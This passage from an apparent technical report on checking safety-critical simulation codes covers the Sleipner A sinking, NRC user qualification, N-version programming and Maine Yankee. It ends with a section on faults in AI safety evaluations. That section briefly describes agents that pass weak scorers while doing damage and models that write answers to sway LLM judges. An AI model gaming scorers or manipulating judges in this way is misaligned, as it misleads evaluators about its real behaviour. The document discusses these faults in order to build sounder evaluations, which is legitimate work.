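An input deck with 199 measured values and one untraceable guess cannot get above level 2, even if the guess hardly affects the result. This strict rule stops a team from hiding a guess among good data. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is less clear, because the standard's summary table requires only "some" inputs to be formally traceable for level 2, while the full definition requires "most".

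The handbook also describes the quality of individual inputs, from "notional" (hypothetical) values through informed estimates, specified values and derived values to measured values. If an input comes from another model, NASA limits its pedigree to that model's credibility level, because otherwise a guess that had passed through the other model could be mistaken for data.

An input with a good pedigree can still be entered incorrectly. The fuel supplier may have measured the conductivity of 3.0 very carefully, and an assessor who looked only at the data sheet might rate it highly. NASA defines pedigree as a record that follows the data to its final form in the calculation, and separately requires a record of the units of all quantities. An assessor who applies both rules properly should find the error.

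NASA sets no minimum level for any factor. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports any shortfall to the people who make the decision. A project can therefore use a level 1 result, but it cannot present it as level 4. Analysts must also record and explain the warning messages from each run. If they use a model outside its validation domain, they must attach a warning to the results and state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. Under that rule, the engineers who used Crater to analyze the Columbia foam strike would have had to attach such a warning.

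### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord near Stavanger to fit the deck on top. The base was a honeycomb of large cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. The smaller three-cornered spaces between the cells were called tricells, and their walls had to withstand the pressure of the water. One wall cracked, and the pumps could not keep up with the leak. Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991) reports that the structure, which cost 1.3 billion kroner ($194 million), sank within minutes in 230 metres of water. Boats rescued all 14 people on board. Later estimates put the total economic loss at about $700 million.

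Statoil, the owner, appointed an investigation group with the research organisation SINTEF as its technical adviser. The investigation, described in 16 reports, attributed the sinking to a serious error in the finite element analysis together with poorly anchored reinforcement in a critical part of the wall. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) says that the builder's own investigators reached the same main conclusion, and that a full-scale trial of eight test sections confirmed the causes.

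Finite element analysis divides a structure into small elements and calculates the stresses in each. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, explains in a benchmark based on the accident that designers often add up these stresses across critical sections to get the forces there, then choose enough steel to resist them. One of these forces is shear, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next and is greatest where the wall meets its supports.

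A simplified example, not a reconstruction of the Sleipner analysis, shows why element size matters. A wall spans 4 metres between two supports, and water about 65 metres deep presses on it with 650 kilonewtons per square metre. For each metre of the wall's height, the total load is 2,600 kilonewtons, so each support carries 1,300. Suppose a designer takes the shear force from the middle of the element nearest the support and treats it as the force at the support.

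| Elements across the wall | Shear force per metre of height | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 650 kN | 50% too low |
| 4 | 975 kN | 25% too low |
| 8 | 1,138 kN | 12.5% too low |
| 16 | 1,219 kN | 6% too low |

Every figure is correct for the middle of its element, so the program would pass its tests. The designer has used too few elements and read the force in the wrong place.

The Sleipner analysis is usually said to have underestimated the shear by about 47%. Bad.Technology's *Sleipner A* gives this figure and attributes the error to a mesh that was too coarse where the tricell walls met. But the same page wrongly reports that a worker died, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure. If the calculated shear was 47% below the true value, the wall had to carry almost 1.9 times the force the designers had planned for.

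The evidence for the consequences is better. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the wall that failed had no stirrups (steel loops that resist shear) because the analysis had seriously underestimated the load. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the builder had continued the stirrups higher up the wall or lengthened another set of steel bars by about half a metre. The input error was therefore dangerous partly because the reinforcement left so little margin.

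The accident happened even though this was the builder's twelfth platform base of this type. A hand calculation like the one above, or a second run with smaller elements, would probably have exposed an error of around 47%. Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, called for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and better coordination between the preliminary design and the finite element analysis. He also wanted commercial programs to calculate the forces more robustly and to warn users automatically about the risk of errors. Software developers can prevent some input errors this way, but an engineer still has to read the warning and know roughly what the answer should be.

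## Training and qualifying the people who run the codes

An engineer who ignores a program's warning can get a dangerous answer from a good code. The NRC wrote in *Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1* (1999) that errors found in safety analyses using large, complex codes are more likely to come from the user than from the code.

The NRC gave no count, and it knew only about errors that someone had found. A colleague can find a wrong pipe diameter by checking a drawing, but a mistake in the code's physics may stay hidden for years, so users could account for a smaller share of all errors than of known ones. The claim is still plausible because many engineers use the same code and report its faults, whereas every new plant needs a new input deck.

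### The NRC's five guidelines

By 1983, more and more operators were doing their own safety analyses instead of paying the reactor's manufacturer to do them. The NRC encouraged this because it helped operators understand their plants. But some operators planned to rely on the code developer's existing tests, and the NRC refused to accept this. Each operator had to compare its own results with experiments, plant data or other benchmarks and submit the comparison, to show that its staff could prepare an input deck, run the code and interpret the output.

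These reports took a lot of work to write and review, and the NRC usually gave the reviews a low priority. In 1999 it offered operators five guidelines to follow instead.

| Guideline | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Use only methods that the NRC has approved generically or accepted for the plant's licence |
| Application procedures | Write in-house instructions on how to apply the code, including its limitations and the NRC's conditions |
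| Training | Make sure that each user has a good working knowledge of the code and the method |
| Comparison calculations | Compare its own results with suitable benchmark data and justify any significant, unexpected or unusual differences |
| Quality assurance and change control | Work under an Appendix B programme, evaluate the developer's updates and tell the developer about errors |

The operator then notifies the NRC at least three months before it first uses the method for licensing, and keeps the documents ready for an audit. The guidelines are voluntary, and they exclude codes for loss-of-coolant accidents, such as those that calculate cladding temperatures after a pipe break.

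The application procedures should prevent misuse of approved codes. For example, an operator might calculate conditions in the hottest part of the core with one supplier's code and the rest of the accident with another's. The NRC warned that such a combination may not give conservative results, so the procedures should control its use but still let engineers run comparisons to show that it is safe.

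A trained user must be able to set up the input, understand and interpret the output, recognise what the code can and cannot do, and follow the application procedure. The trainer must be the code's developer or someone who has already qualified in its use. In replies to public comments, the NRC staff accepted on-the-job training as well as classes (Travers, 1999, *Proposed NRC Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1*). The guideline sets no minimum hours, examination or renewal date. If a senior analyst has always left an important switch at its default setting, everyone that analyst trains may do the same.

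An operator can compare its calculations with tests from the plant's startup, detector readings from normal operation, published benchmarks, a more detailed code or an analysis that the NRC has already accepted. Commonwealth Edison, a plant operator, objected that one reviewer might accept an explanation for a difference that another would reject. The NRC responded by requiring operators to justify only significant differences, but someone still has to decide which differences are significant.

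The guideline also asks the operator, rather than each user, to make the comparison. If the engineer who made the comparison leaves, the report stays on file, but the successor may never have reproduced a known result with the code.

### Teams with the same code

The best-known evidence on users comes from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's international standard problems. The experiments usually take place in a scaled-down model of a reactor's cooling system, and each team prepares its own input deck. Some of the exercises are blind, while in others the teams already know the measurements.

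Many teams used the same version of the same code, so the organisers could see differences in their results that the code alone did not explain. D'Auria called this the user effect in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions* (1990). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines it as any difference between calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications for a given plant or test facility.

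The agency found examples in several kinds of experiment:

- water refilling a hot, dry core
- water circulating without pumps
- a loss of the water supply to the steam generators
- two small pipe breaks, one of them without high-pressure emergency injection

The report found that the results "varied widely" whichever code the teams used, and concluded that users have a dominant effect on the calculated behaviour. It gave no range in degrees or per cent, so it can't be used to decide how much margin to add for the user. It also noted that people had expected more advanced codes to reduce the effect drastically, but many standard problems showed they had not.

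Some exercises could not separate the effect of the user from the effect of the code. In *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions*, six teams from European research centres modelled one natural circulation test with five codes. At most two teams can have used the same code, so a difference between the results of any other pair could come from the code, the team or both. To separate these effects, several teams would have to use each code, and ideally each team would use several codes.

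The user effect also complicates validation, because someone has to prepare the input deck for each experiment. A poor user can get inaccurate results from a good code. Very experienced users sometimes adjust the input deck to compensate for a weak code's known limitations, so an ordinary user may not get the same accuracy from it.

### What the users did differently

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency named eight main sources of the user effect.

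| Source | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Division into cells | How a team represents a three-dimensional vessel as a network of mostly one-dimensional channels |
| Code options and model parameters | Which formulas a team selects, and uncertain values such as pressure losses |
| System characteristics | Small leaks past the main flow path, and where the system loses heat |
| Components | Data for pumps, valves and separators, sometimes extrapolated from smaller devices |
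| Initial and boundary conditions | Whether the calculation has settled before the accident starts |
| Properties | Values for details such as the gap between fuel and cladding |
| Time steps | How far the code moves forward in time with each calculation |
| Input errors | Wrong entries that the automatic checks did not catch |

Most of these are matters of judgement, and competent engineers could defend different choices. The effect of the time step is the easiest to demonstrate. Suppose a piece of metal is 500 °C hotter than the surrounding water, and at every moment the difference is shrinking at a rate of a tenth of its current value per second. After 20 seconds the exact difference is 500 × e⁻², or about 68 °C. A simple "explicit" method calculates the cooling rate at the start of each step and keeps it constant throughout the step, so a step of h seconds multiplies the difference by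 1 − h/10.

| Time step | Calculated difference after 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 31 °C |
| 2 seconds | 54 °C |
| 1 second | 61 °C |
| 0.1 seconds | 67 °C |

Four users could get these four answers from the same code and the same description of the metal. Most reactor codes adjust the time step automatically, but users can override it when a calculation runs into trouble. The agency's report recommends repeating the calculation with different time steps to see whether the answer stops changing.

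Some of the causes are not really the user's fault. The agency also listed incomplete guidelines, poorly defined measurement errors and missing information about the test facility, which teams replaced with unqualified data. The compiler (the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run) and the computer also affected the results. Under the agency's definition, a difference in results caused by using different computers counts as a user effect even if both users made identical choices.

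### Fewer differences or fewer errors

The agency recommended better training, more detailed user guidelines, checks on input decks and improvements to the codes, such as automatic cell refinement. It also wanted users to stop matching experiments by setting physical parameters to unrealistic values. An analyst can get a system code running in a few days and build an unqualified deck for a whole plant in a few weeks, a practice the agency discouraged.

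Organisations can also freeze a method by writing down the scenario, assumptions and cell layout that every analyst must use. This makes the results more similar, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the measured temperature in an experiment is 1,000 °C and four teams calculate 900, 950, 1,050 and 1,100 °C. After they adopt a common method, they calculate 895, 900, 900 and 905 °C. The spread has fallen from 200 °C to 10 °C, but the average, which used to match the measurement, is now 100 °C too low. A frozen method therefore needs its own validation, especially since people can no longer see from the teams' disagreement that the calculated temperature is uncertain.

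Graphical interfaces can reject inconsistent choices and give users more time to check the input, but they also isolate users from the calculation. The agency recommended such interfaces, but its report also repeats a warning from a committee of regulators against treating codes as black boxes. Showing users every setting made automatically would reduce this problem.

### Qualifying the people who oversee software

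The people who inspect safety software also need to understand it. The Department of Energy's *Safety Software Quality Assurance Functional Area Qualification Standard* (2003) covers department staff who guide, oversee or evaluate such software. It followed from the same 2002 recommendation by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that led to the toolbox codes.

The standard lists twelve competencies. Three concern how software relates to the facility and to the problem it is meant to solve. Eight cover the software life cycle, requirements, design, coding, verification and validation, software safety analysis, maintenance and configuration management. The last concerns quality assurance programmes as a whole.

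Of the twelve competencies in the standard, staff need only "familiarity" with two, design and coding, enough to discuss them with people who know more. For the other ten they need a "working level" of knowledge, enough to monitor and assess the work, apply standards and know when to consult an expert. The standard also defines an "expert level", for people who can give advice where no procedure exists, but does not require it for any of the twelve.

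Each competency comes with examples of what a person should be able to do. For verification and validation, these include explaining how the process differs between custom and purchased software, describing the controls on spreadsheet calculations, and conducting or reviewing an actual assessment. None of the examples involves running a safety analysis code. An overseer can therefore qualify without having prepared an input deck, even though the job includes evaluating the training of people who do.

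A qualifying official, supervisor or team leader documents that the person has attained each competency, following the local office's plan. Offices can also waive a competency on the basis of earlier education, certification or experience, sometimes after a written or oral test, but under the standard they should do this sparingly. Offices are supposed to use the same standard so that staff can keep their qualification when they move. Because there is no common examination, however, one office may accept a short conversation where another requires a finished assessment.

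The standard also requires qualified staff to keep learning and to spend at least 160 hours a year, about four working weeks, doing the job at a department facility. This is useful because someone can keep a certificate for decades without practising. According to the Department of Energy, a new edition replaced the standard in 2011. The new edition does not settle how the department's contractors should qualify their staff. *How do you Qualify your SQA SMEs, if at all?*, a panel of contractor staff by Renner, Pope and Vincent, presented the 2011 edition and a site-developed programme as two alternatives.

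### Credentials, practice and known results

Managers can judge competence by credentials, by supervised practice, or by asking a person to reproduce a known result, and most employers combine these methods. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency surveyed eleven organisations in eight countries and found that they generally hired analysts based on a degree and training records, then judged them on their projects, including how many they had done with and without supervision. The analysts' managers were always responsible for the assessment.

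Credentials are quick to check and remain valid when someone changes jobs, but they are little evidence that the holder understands a particular code. The Department of Energy's *Software Quality Assurance Training* reports that the public course that best matched the department's 2003 standard was a software quality engineering course from the American Society for Quality. Someone who completes that course may be very good at reviewing test plans but still not notice that a reactor model contains too little water.

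Supervised practice lets a senior analyst see how a trainee chooses cells, looks for missing data and reacts to a strange result. It probably teaches judgement better than a course does. But trainees also learn the supervisor's mistakes, and a manager who urgently needs another analyst has a reason to approve a trainee early. Supervised practice is also hard to compare between organisations, because a trainee's 20 projects at one organisation may have been minor variations on a single input deck.

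Reproducing a known result is the most objective of the three, because the trainee's answer can be compared with a measurement. But it is easy to pass with a wrong pipe length in the input deck by adjusting an uncertain coefficient until the answer fits. A trainee who starts with the developer's finished deck shows only that they can start the program.

A better test would withhold the measured result from the trainee and require them to build the input deck from drawings. The supervisor should also review every run, not just the last. The agency already wanted analysts to record each run of a sensitivity study. Even then, passing would show only that the trainee can handle similar problems, just as a successful test of a code supports its use only on similar problems.

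Khedr, Adorni and D'Auria wrote in *The Effect of Code User and Boundary Conditions on RELAP Calculations* (2005) that a realistic safety evaluation requires qualified codes, users and cell layouts. It makes sense to list the layout separately, because a qualified user can still produce a poor one.

### Whether training reduces errors

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that organisations had found user training effective, along with programs that help prepare input and examine output. It based this on earlier reports and the survey, and cited no measurements of errors with and without training. The NRC also cited no such measurements to support its guidelines. The standard problems show that users affect the results, but the OECD agency said only that some of the scatter "might" come from inexperienced users.

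Experienced teams often also have better guidelines, more colleagues to consult and more time, so comparing them with new teams would not show whether training reduces errors. A proper study would randomly assign analysts to receive the training now or later, then give them all the same problem, without the answer, before the second group is trained. If 30% of untrained analysts made a serious error and training halved this to 15%, the study would need about 120 analysts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A standard problem with a dozen teams is far too small to detect it reliably.

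Counting smaller mistakes would be easier. A site could plant 20 errors in an input deck, such as wrong units, outdated dimensions and missing options, and count how many each analyst finds before and after a course, using different errors each time. With 20 chances per person, a few dozen analysts might be enough to show a large improvement. The test would measure only how well analysts check a deck, not how well they choose cells or interpret results, but it would show whether the course had taught them to find the kinds of mistakes that the NRC has attributed to users since 1983.

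## Independent review

A trained analyst can still misread a drawing, and will probably misread it again when checking their own work. The rules for safety codes therefore require a second person to check the work. That person may be a colleague in the same office or someone at a government agency that has its own code.

### From a colleague to the regulator

Titles and forms differ, but most reviews of a safety analysis happen at one of four levels.

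| Reviewer | Receives | Does | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who did not do the calculation | The calculation, the input deck and the drawings and data behind them | Checks inputs and assumptions, and repeats key steps | The calculation itself, as its checker |
| A separate verification group | Requirements, design, code and test results, often while development is still going on | Plans its own analyses and tests, and reports anomalies | Its own verification report |
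| An outside body | The documentation, a list of known errors and usually a copy of the code | Compares the work with set criteria, or reruns selected cases | A report to whoever commissioned it |
| The regulator | Reports on the code, the method and the plant | Asks written questions, and may run its own code | A safety evaluation, often with limits on how to use the method |

Appendix B, the NRC's quality regulation, requires the people who verify a design to be different from those who produced it, but allows them to work for the same organisation. A colleague knows the plant and can quickly find a wrong pipe diameter, but may have learned the same bad habits as the designer from the same senior analyst.

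A verification group can find a missing requirement before anyone has written code for it. NASA runs such a programme and reports that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA is promoting its own programme and gives no count of the problems, but the claim fits what is known about errors in long-used codes.

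Outside reviewers are often national laboratories. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, Valente and Yang reviewed an industry accident code for the NRC (*MAAP 3.0B Code Evaluation*, 1992). The evaluators of the Department of Energy's toolbox codes were also outside reviewers. An outsider has less to lose by criticising the work, but needs time to learn the code and may see only what the developer sends.

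For emergency cooling calculations, the NRC generally receives three reports, one on the codes, one on how they work together and one on the plant. Its staff can also build their own input deck and run their own code. If the applicant calculates a peak temperature of 1,950 °F and the NRC calculates 2,250 °F, someone has to explain the difference. But the two codes may share an origin. According to the NRC's *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (1997), two utilities and two fuel suppliers had based their methods partly on versions of RELAP, a code the NRC developed. If the agency checks one of these methods with RELAP, both calculations may contain the same error inherited from RELAP.

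### Three methods of design verification

NQA-1 gives reviewers three methods, which they can combine.

In a design review, the reviewer reads the work critically and checks whether the analyst chose the right inputs, stated the assumptions and used a suitable method, and whether the result is reasonable. In an alternate calculation, the reviewer works out the answer another way, perhaps by hand or with a different code. The reviewer still has to examine the inputs and assumptions, because a second method that starts from the same wrong pipe diameter will also give a wrong answer. In a qualification test, engineers test the real equipment or a model of it under the worst conditions it has to withstand.

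Reviewers of accident analyses mostly have to rely on reading and alternate calculations, because they cannot run a full-scale test. A hand calculation of the shear force in the wall of Sleipner A would have been an alternate calculation.

Under NQA-1, an analyst's supervisor can verify the work only if the supervisor did not dictate the approach or set the inputs, or if no one else in the organisation is competent to do it. A small group could easily meet the second condition, though an outside check would be most useful there. The Department of Energy (2003) gave the independence of verification from development as one reason for recommending the standard for its safety software.

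### Who checks, who decides and who pays

In NQA-1, independence depends mainly on whether the reviewer did the original work. IEEE 1012, the verification standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also covers who manages the reviewers and who pays them. An annex to the 2004 edition distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, though it is guidance rather than a requirement (IEEE, 2005). The current edition is IEEE (2025).

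Suppose a company uses an accident code it developed to analyse a reactor, then pays a contractor to check the analysis. The contractor prepares a new input deck from the plant's drawings but runs the same code.

| Independence | What it requires | Does the contractor have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The reviewers had no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools | Partly: the people are new, but the code is the same |
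| Managerial | The reviewers choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without the developer's approval | Only if the contract says so |
| Financial | Someone other than the developer controls the reviewers' budget | No |

Having a contractor repeat the company's analysis with the same code is still useful. If the company entered a wrong pipe diameter, the contractor's result will probably differ. But if the code calculates temperatures that are 100 °F too low, both results will have the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it. IEEE 1012 allows shared tools if separate ones would cost too much, provided the reviewers test them for errors that could hide other errors. The contractor should therefore at least run the code on problems with known answers.

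Payment is harder to deal with, because a company that pays for the review of its own code can influence the result without asking for a favourable report. It can limit the contract to easy cases, refuse more money when the contractor finds something odd, or hire someone else next year. A contract that fixes the budget in advance and lets the contractor choose the cases and report directly to the regulator would prevent much of this. It would be better still if the plant's owner or the regulator held the money. Similarly, it would be better if someone other than the developer held the money for outside evaluations of AI models.

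The contractor would probably qualify as a reviewer under NQA-1, since it did none of the original work. Some public bodies are stricter. JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, a Malaysian government guideline, requires technical, managerial, operational and financial independence from the development team at every stage, from requirements to maintenance.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An alternate calculation is most useful if the two calculations go wrong in different cases. Some engineers have built safety systems on the assumption that they do. In "N-version programming", separate teams each write their own version of a program, all versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together only once in a million cases.

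In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

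This produced 27 versions, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. The researchers ran them all on one million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of the tests.

But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests. Given how often each version failed, just under 130 such tests would be expected if the failures were independent. In two of the tests, eight versions failed at once. The researchers rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5; the threshold at their chosen significance level was 2.33.

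The total does not show the large differences between pairs of versions. The expected numbers in this table come from multiplying the failure rates of the two versions in each pair.

| Versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |

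Versions 6 and 22 came close to independence. But every time version 8 failed, version 20 failed too, although they were written at different universities. Anyone checking version 8 against version 20 would therefore have been comparing two wrong answers whenever version 8 failed. The comparison might still have revealed some of the errors, because the experiment counted failures on the same test whether or not the wrong answers matched.

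About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

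The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing the work inaccurately. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

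Interest in N-version programming is growing again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if the same model writes every version, the versions could easily share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Agreement between two calculations is weaker evidence than their individual error rates suggest, because the calculations may share sources of error. Suppose each has a 10% chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, both calculations are wrong 1% of the time. If half of the errors come from a shared source, such as an outdated drawing, both are wrong a little more than 5% of the time. Before relying on an alternate calculation, the reviewer should list what it shares with the original (drawings, property tables, formulas, the analysts' teachers) and change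 as much of this as possible. A rough hand calculation from different data may be a better check than a second detailed code that uses the same formulas.

### Maine Yankee

Maine Yankee, a nuclear power plant in Maine, was licensed to run at 2,440 megawatts of heat, a limit the NRC later raised in steps to 2,700. A contractor, Yankee Atomic Electric Company, did the plant's accident analyses and had developed the code for analysing small pipe breaks, RELAP5YA, from the NRC's RELAP. The NRC approved RELAP5YA for Maine Yankee in January 1989, subject to conditions.

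On 4 December 1995, the NRC received anonymous allegations that the contractor had knowingly done inadequate analyses to support the power increases. The agency sent a team to the contractor's headquarters that month. On 3 January 1996, while the plant was shut down for refuelling and repairs, the NRC ordered that its power not exceed 2,440 megawatts after restart. The agency judged the reduction necessary to allow for uncertainties in the small-break model.

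The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1998) explains that the engineers had not searched the full range of break sizes for the worst one. The NRC had approved RELAP5YA for breaks of up to 0.7 square feet, but the plant model became unstable and stopped at 0.35. Up to that size, the temperature was highest for a break of 0.15 square feet and fell for larger breaks, so the engineers concluded that they had found the worst case. But for about 20 years, the plant's previous method had put the worst small break at about 0.5 square feet, in the range that the new model could not calculate. The method for large breaks had not covered that range either.

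The contractor's technical report stated that the model could not calculate the larger breaks, so a reviewer could have found the gap without running a code, by comparing the break sizes in the report with those in the regulation. The NRC's investigators thought that the violations were deliberate. The NRC's staff disagreed about the plant's operator and concluded that people had used poor judgement in performing and reviewing the analyses.

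The NRC's own review had been weak too. The agency had reviewed the code separately from its application to the plant, and its staff did not know until December 1995 that the operator had failed to meet five of the conditions. In May 1989, an NRC project manager had closed the matter by letter three days after the operator said by phone that it would use the code for its next fuel load. The operator did not use it until 1993. The agency's inspector general found that none of the staff copied on the letter had questioned it, so the distribution list could give a false impression of several layers of review.

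An NRC task group then examined how the agency had reviewed other companies' emergency cooling methods. It found no record that staff had ever verified whether users met the conditions of approval. It also found that only two methods had been approved without a sample application, RELAP5YA and a Siemens method for large breaks, and both later turned out to have problems. Two cases are weak evidence, but asking for a sample application takes little effort, and the group recommended it.

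The NRC told its technical staff to stop imposing conditions in these approvals and to obtain commitments from the companies instead. This may not have been an improvement, since the agency's lawyers had pointed out that commitments are legally binding only if an order or a licence includes them. The NRC also withheld its guidelines for operators' own safety analyses until it had reviewed the case.

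The chairman of the NRC also ordered a wider assessment of the plant. The NRC's *Independent Safety Assessment of Maine Yankee Rates Operations Adequate with Significant Weaknesses* (1996) named economic pressure to contain costs as one of two root causes of the plant's problems. The agency also had an outside panel review the assessment team's findings. Later analysis showed that the gap had not affected safety, because large breaks were the limiting case. In 1998 the NRC classed the two main violations together at Severity Level II, "very significant regulatory concern", but did not fine the operator. The plant had closed permanently the year before, and nearly all of its managers had been replaced.

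### Recommendation 2002-1

The regulator was able to limit the Maine Yankee reactor's power within a month. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy, needed much longer.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Quality Assurance for Safety-Related Software* (Recommendation 2002-1, 2002) shows that the Department of Energy had known for years that its software quality assurance was inadequate. The department warned of the problem in a bulletin in December 1989, and in 1997 one of its own assessments found that only a small fraction of its accident analysis codes met current industry standards. In January 2000, the board sent the department its critical technical report and asked for a plan within 60 days. The department took more than eight months to send one, which the board found insufficient. The board asked for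 another plan but never received it. A further attempt stalled because of disagreements within the department about objectives and funding.

In September 2002 the board unanimously approved the recommendation. It asked the department to:

- define who was responsible for software quality
- give those duties to people with the necessary expertise
- identify recommended codes for safety analysis and design
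- name an organisation to look after each code
- write requirements for grading, testing and user training
- identify areas that needed more research

The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation, and its response included the toolbox codes, the qualification standard for its own staff and the ten work activities. In February 2008 it was still writing to the board about unfinished commitments, according to its *Rec. 2002-1 Quality Assurance for Safety-Related Software*.

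The board got these changes by reading the department's documents, comparing sites and asking repeatedly in public, without having to recalculate any accidents. But an outside reviewer that cannot give orders depends on the continued agreement of the organization it reviews. The department has since dropped some of the requirements it adopted in response to the board.

### The cost of review, and how deep it should go

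Yankee Atomic submitted RELAP5YA to the NRC in October 1982, and the agency approved it six years later. The NRC admits that reviews of emergency cooling methods can take a very long time. Delay can affect safety, because a plant may have to keep using an older method while a better one awaits approval.

It is impossible to review everything thoroughly. If an outside body needed three months of one person's time to check a dose calculation, a site with 400 such calculations would have to pay for 100 person-years of work.

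The usual response is to grade the depth of review. IEEE defines four integrity levels for software and sets minimum verification tasks for each, which become more intense and formal at higher levels. NASA ranks a system's capabilities by risk to decide where its independent reviewers should concentrate. A site could have colleagues check all 400 calculations and send only the ten that determine safety equipment to an outside body, which would reduce the outside work to two and a half years.

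Grading should not assume that a later reviewer will catch what an earlier one missed. In its 2003 plan for the toolbox codes, DOE distinguished software whose output people use directly to operate equipment from software whose output someone evaluates first, but required the most stringent controls for both.

The amount of review matters less than what gets reviewed. At Maine Yankee, the NRC spent six years reviewing the code and then hardly looked at how the plant used it. A few days spent comparing the finished analysis with the regulation and the conditions of approval would probably have achieved more than another year on the code.

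A site can also check whether its grading works by sending some low-grade calculations, chosen at random, for a thorough outside review. If 20 of the 400 calculations contain serious errors, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Analysts would also have a reason to take care with every calculation, because they would not know which ones the site would pick.

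## How AI evaluation software produces a score, and the faults found in it

Researchers have found faults in every part of AI safety evaluations: the tasks, the computer environment the model works in, the scorer and the program that combines the marks. Some were in tests that AI developers had been using for more than a year.

### From an answer to a mark

The simplest scorer compares the model's answer with a stored one. This works well for a hidden flag, an arbitrary string that nobody can guess, but less well for most other questions. If the stored answer is "4 metres", an exact comparison rejects "4 m" and "The answer is 4 metres". A more tolerant scorer accepts any answer that contains the stored one, but it also accepts "not 4 metres" and a list of every length from 1 to 10 metres.

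If the model has to write a program, the scorer can run tests on it, but the tests cover only the cases their author thought of. If the model has to change something, such as a flight booking, the scorer can compare the final state of the booking database with the correct one. It has to accept every correct outcome and check that records that should have stayed the same did so. Otherwise an agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own) could move one passenger to the right flight, delete another passenger's booking and still get a full score.

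An LLM judge can mark answers that have no single correct form, for example by deciding whether an answer would really help someone commit a crime. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls for evidence of a judge's accuracy, agreement with humans and consistency when it marks the same answer twice. It also calls for judges to resist answers that a model has written to influence them.

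### From marks to a score

Most evaluations report the share of tasks the model solved. A model's output on the same task can vary, so careful testers run each task several times, and how they combine the runs can greatly change the result.

τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scorer) in which agents act as customer service staff, usually reports "pass^k", the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k runs. Two agents with the same average score can have different pass^k scores. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70% of the tasks and always fails the others, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each run. Both average 70%, but for five runs, agent A's pass^k is 70% and agent B's is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

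Testers have to estimate the probability that an agent succeeds k times in a row from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, the estimate is 56/252, or 22%. The paper then averages these estimates over the tasks.

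Pass^k suits an airline that needs reliable service, but it could be badly misleading as a measure of a dangerous capability, because an attacker may need only one success. Agent B would succeed at least once in five attempts on 99.8% of the tasks.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, works out how long each of its software tasks would take a skilled person. It then combines a model's marks by fitting a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths, and reports the length at which the curve passes 50% as the model's "time horizon". In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a four-hour horizon refers to four hours of human labour, not to how long a model can work alone. The note also warns that many people overstate how precise the figures are.

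The human times are often estimates, which is one reason for caution. According to METR (2026), the January 2026 version of the task suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 dangerous questions and an LLM judge marks 80 of the answers as harmful. To estimate how many are actually harmful, the tester needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers it marks as harmful, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers it marks as harmless. The tester can measure both on a calibration set of answers that people have also marked.

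The judge's harmful marks include the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it gets wrong, so

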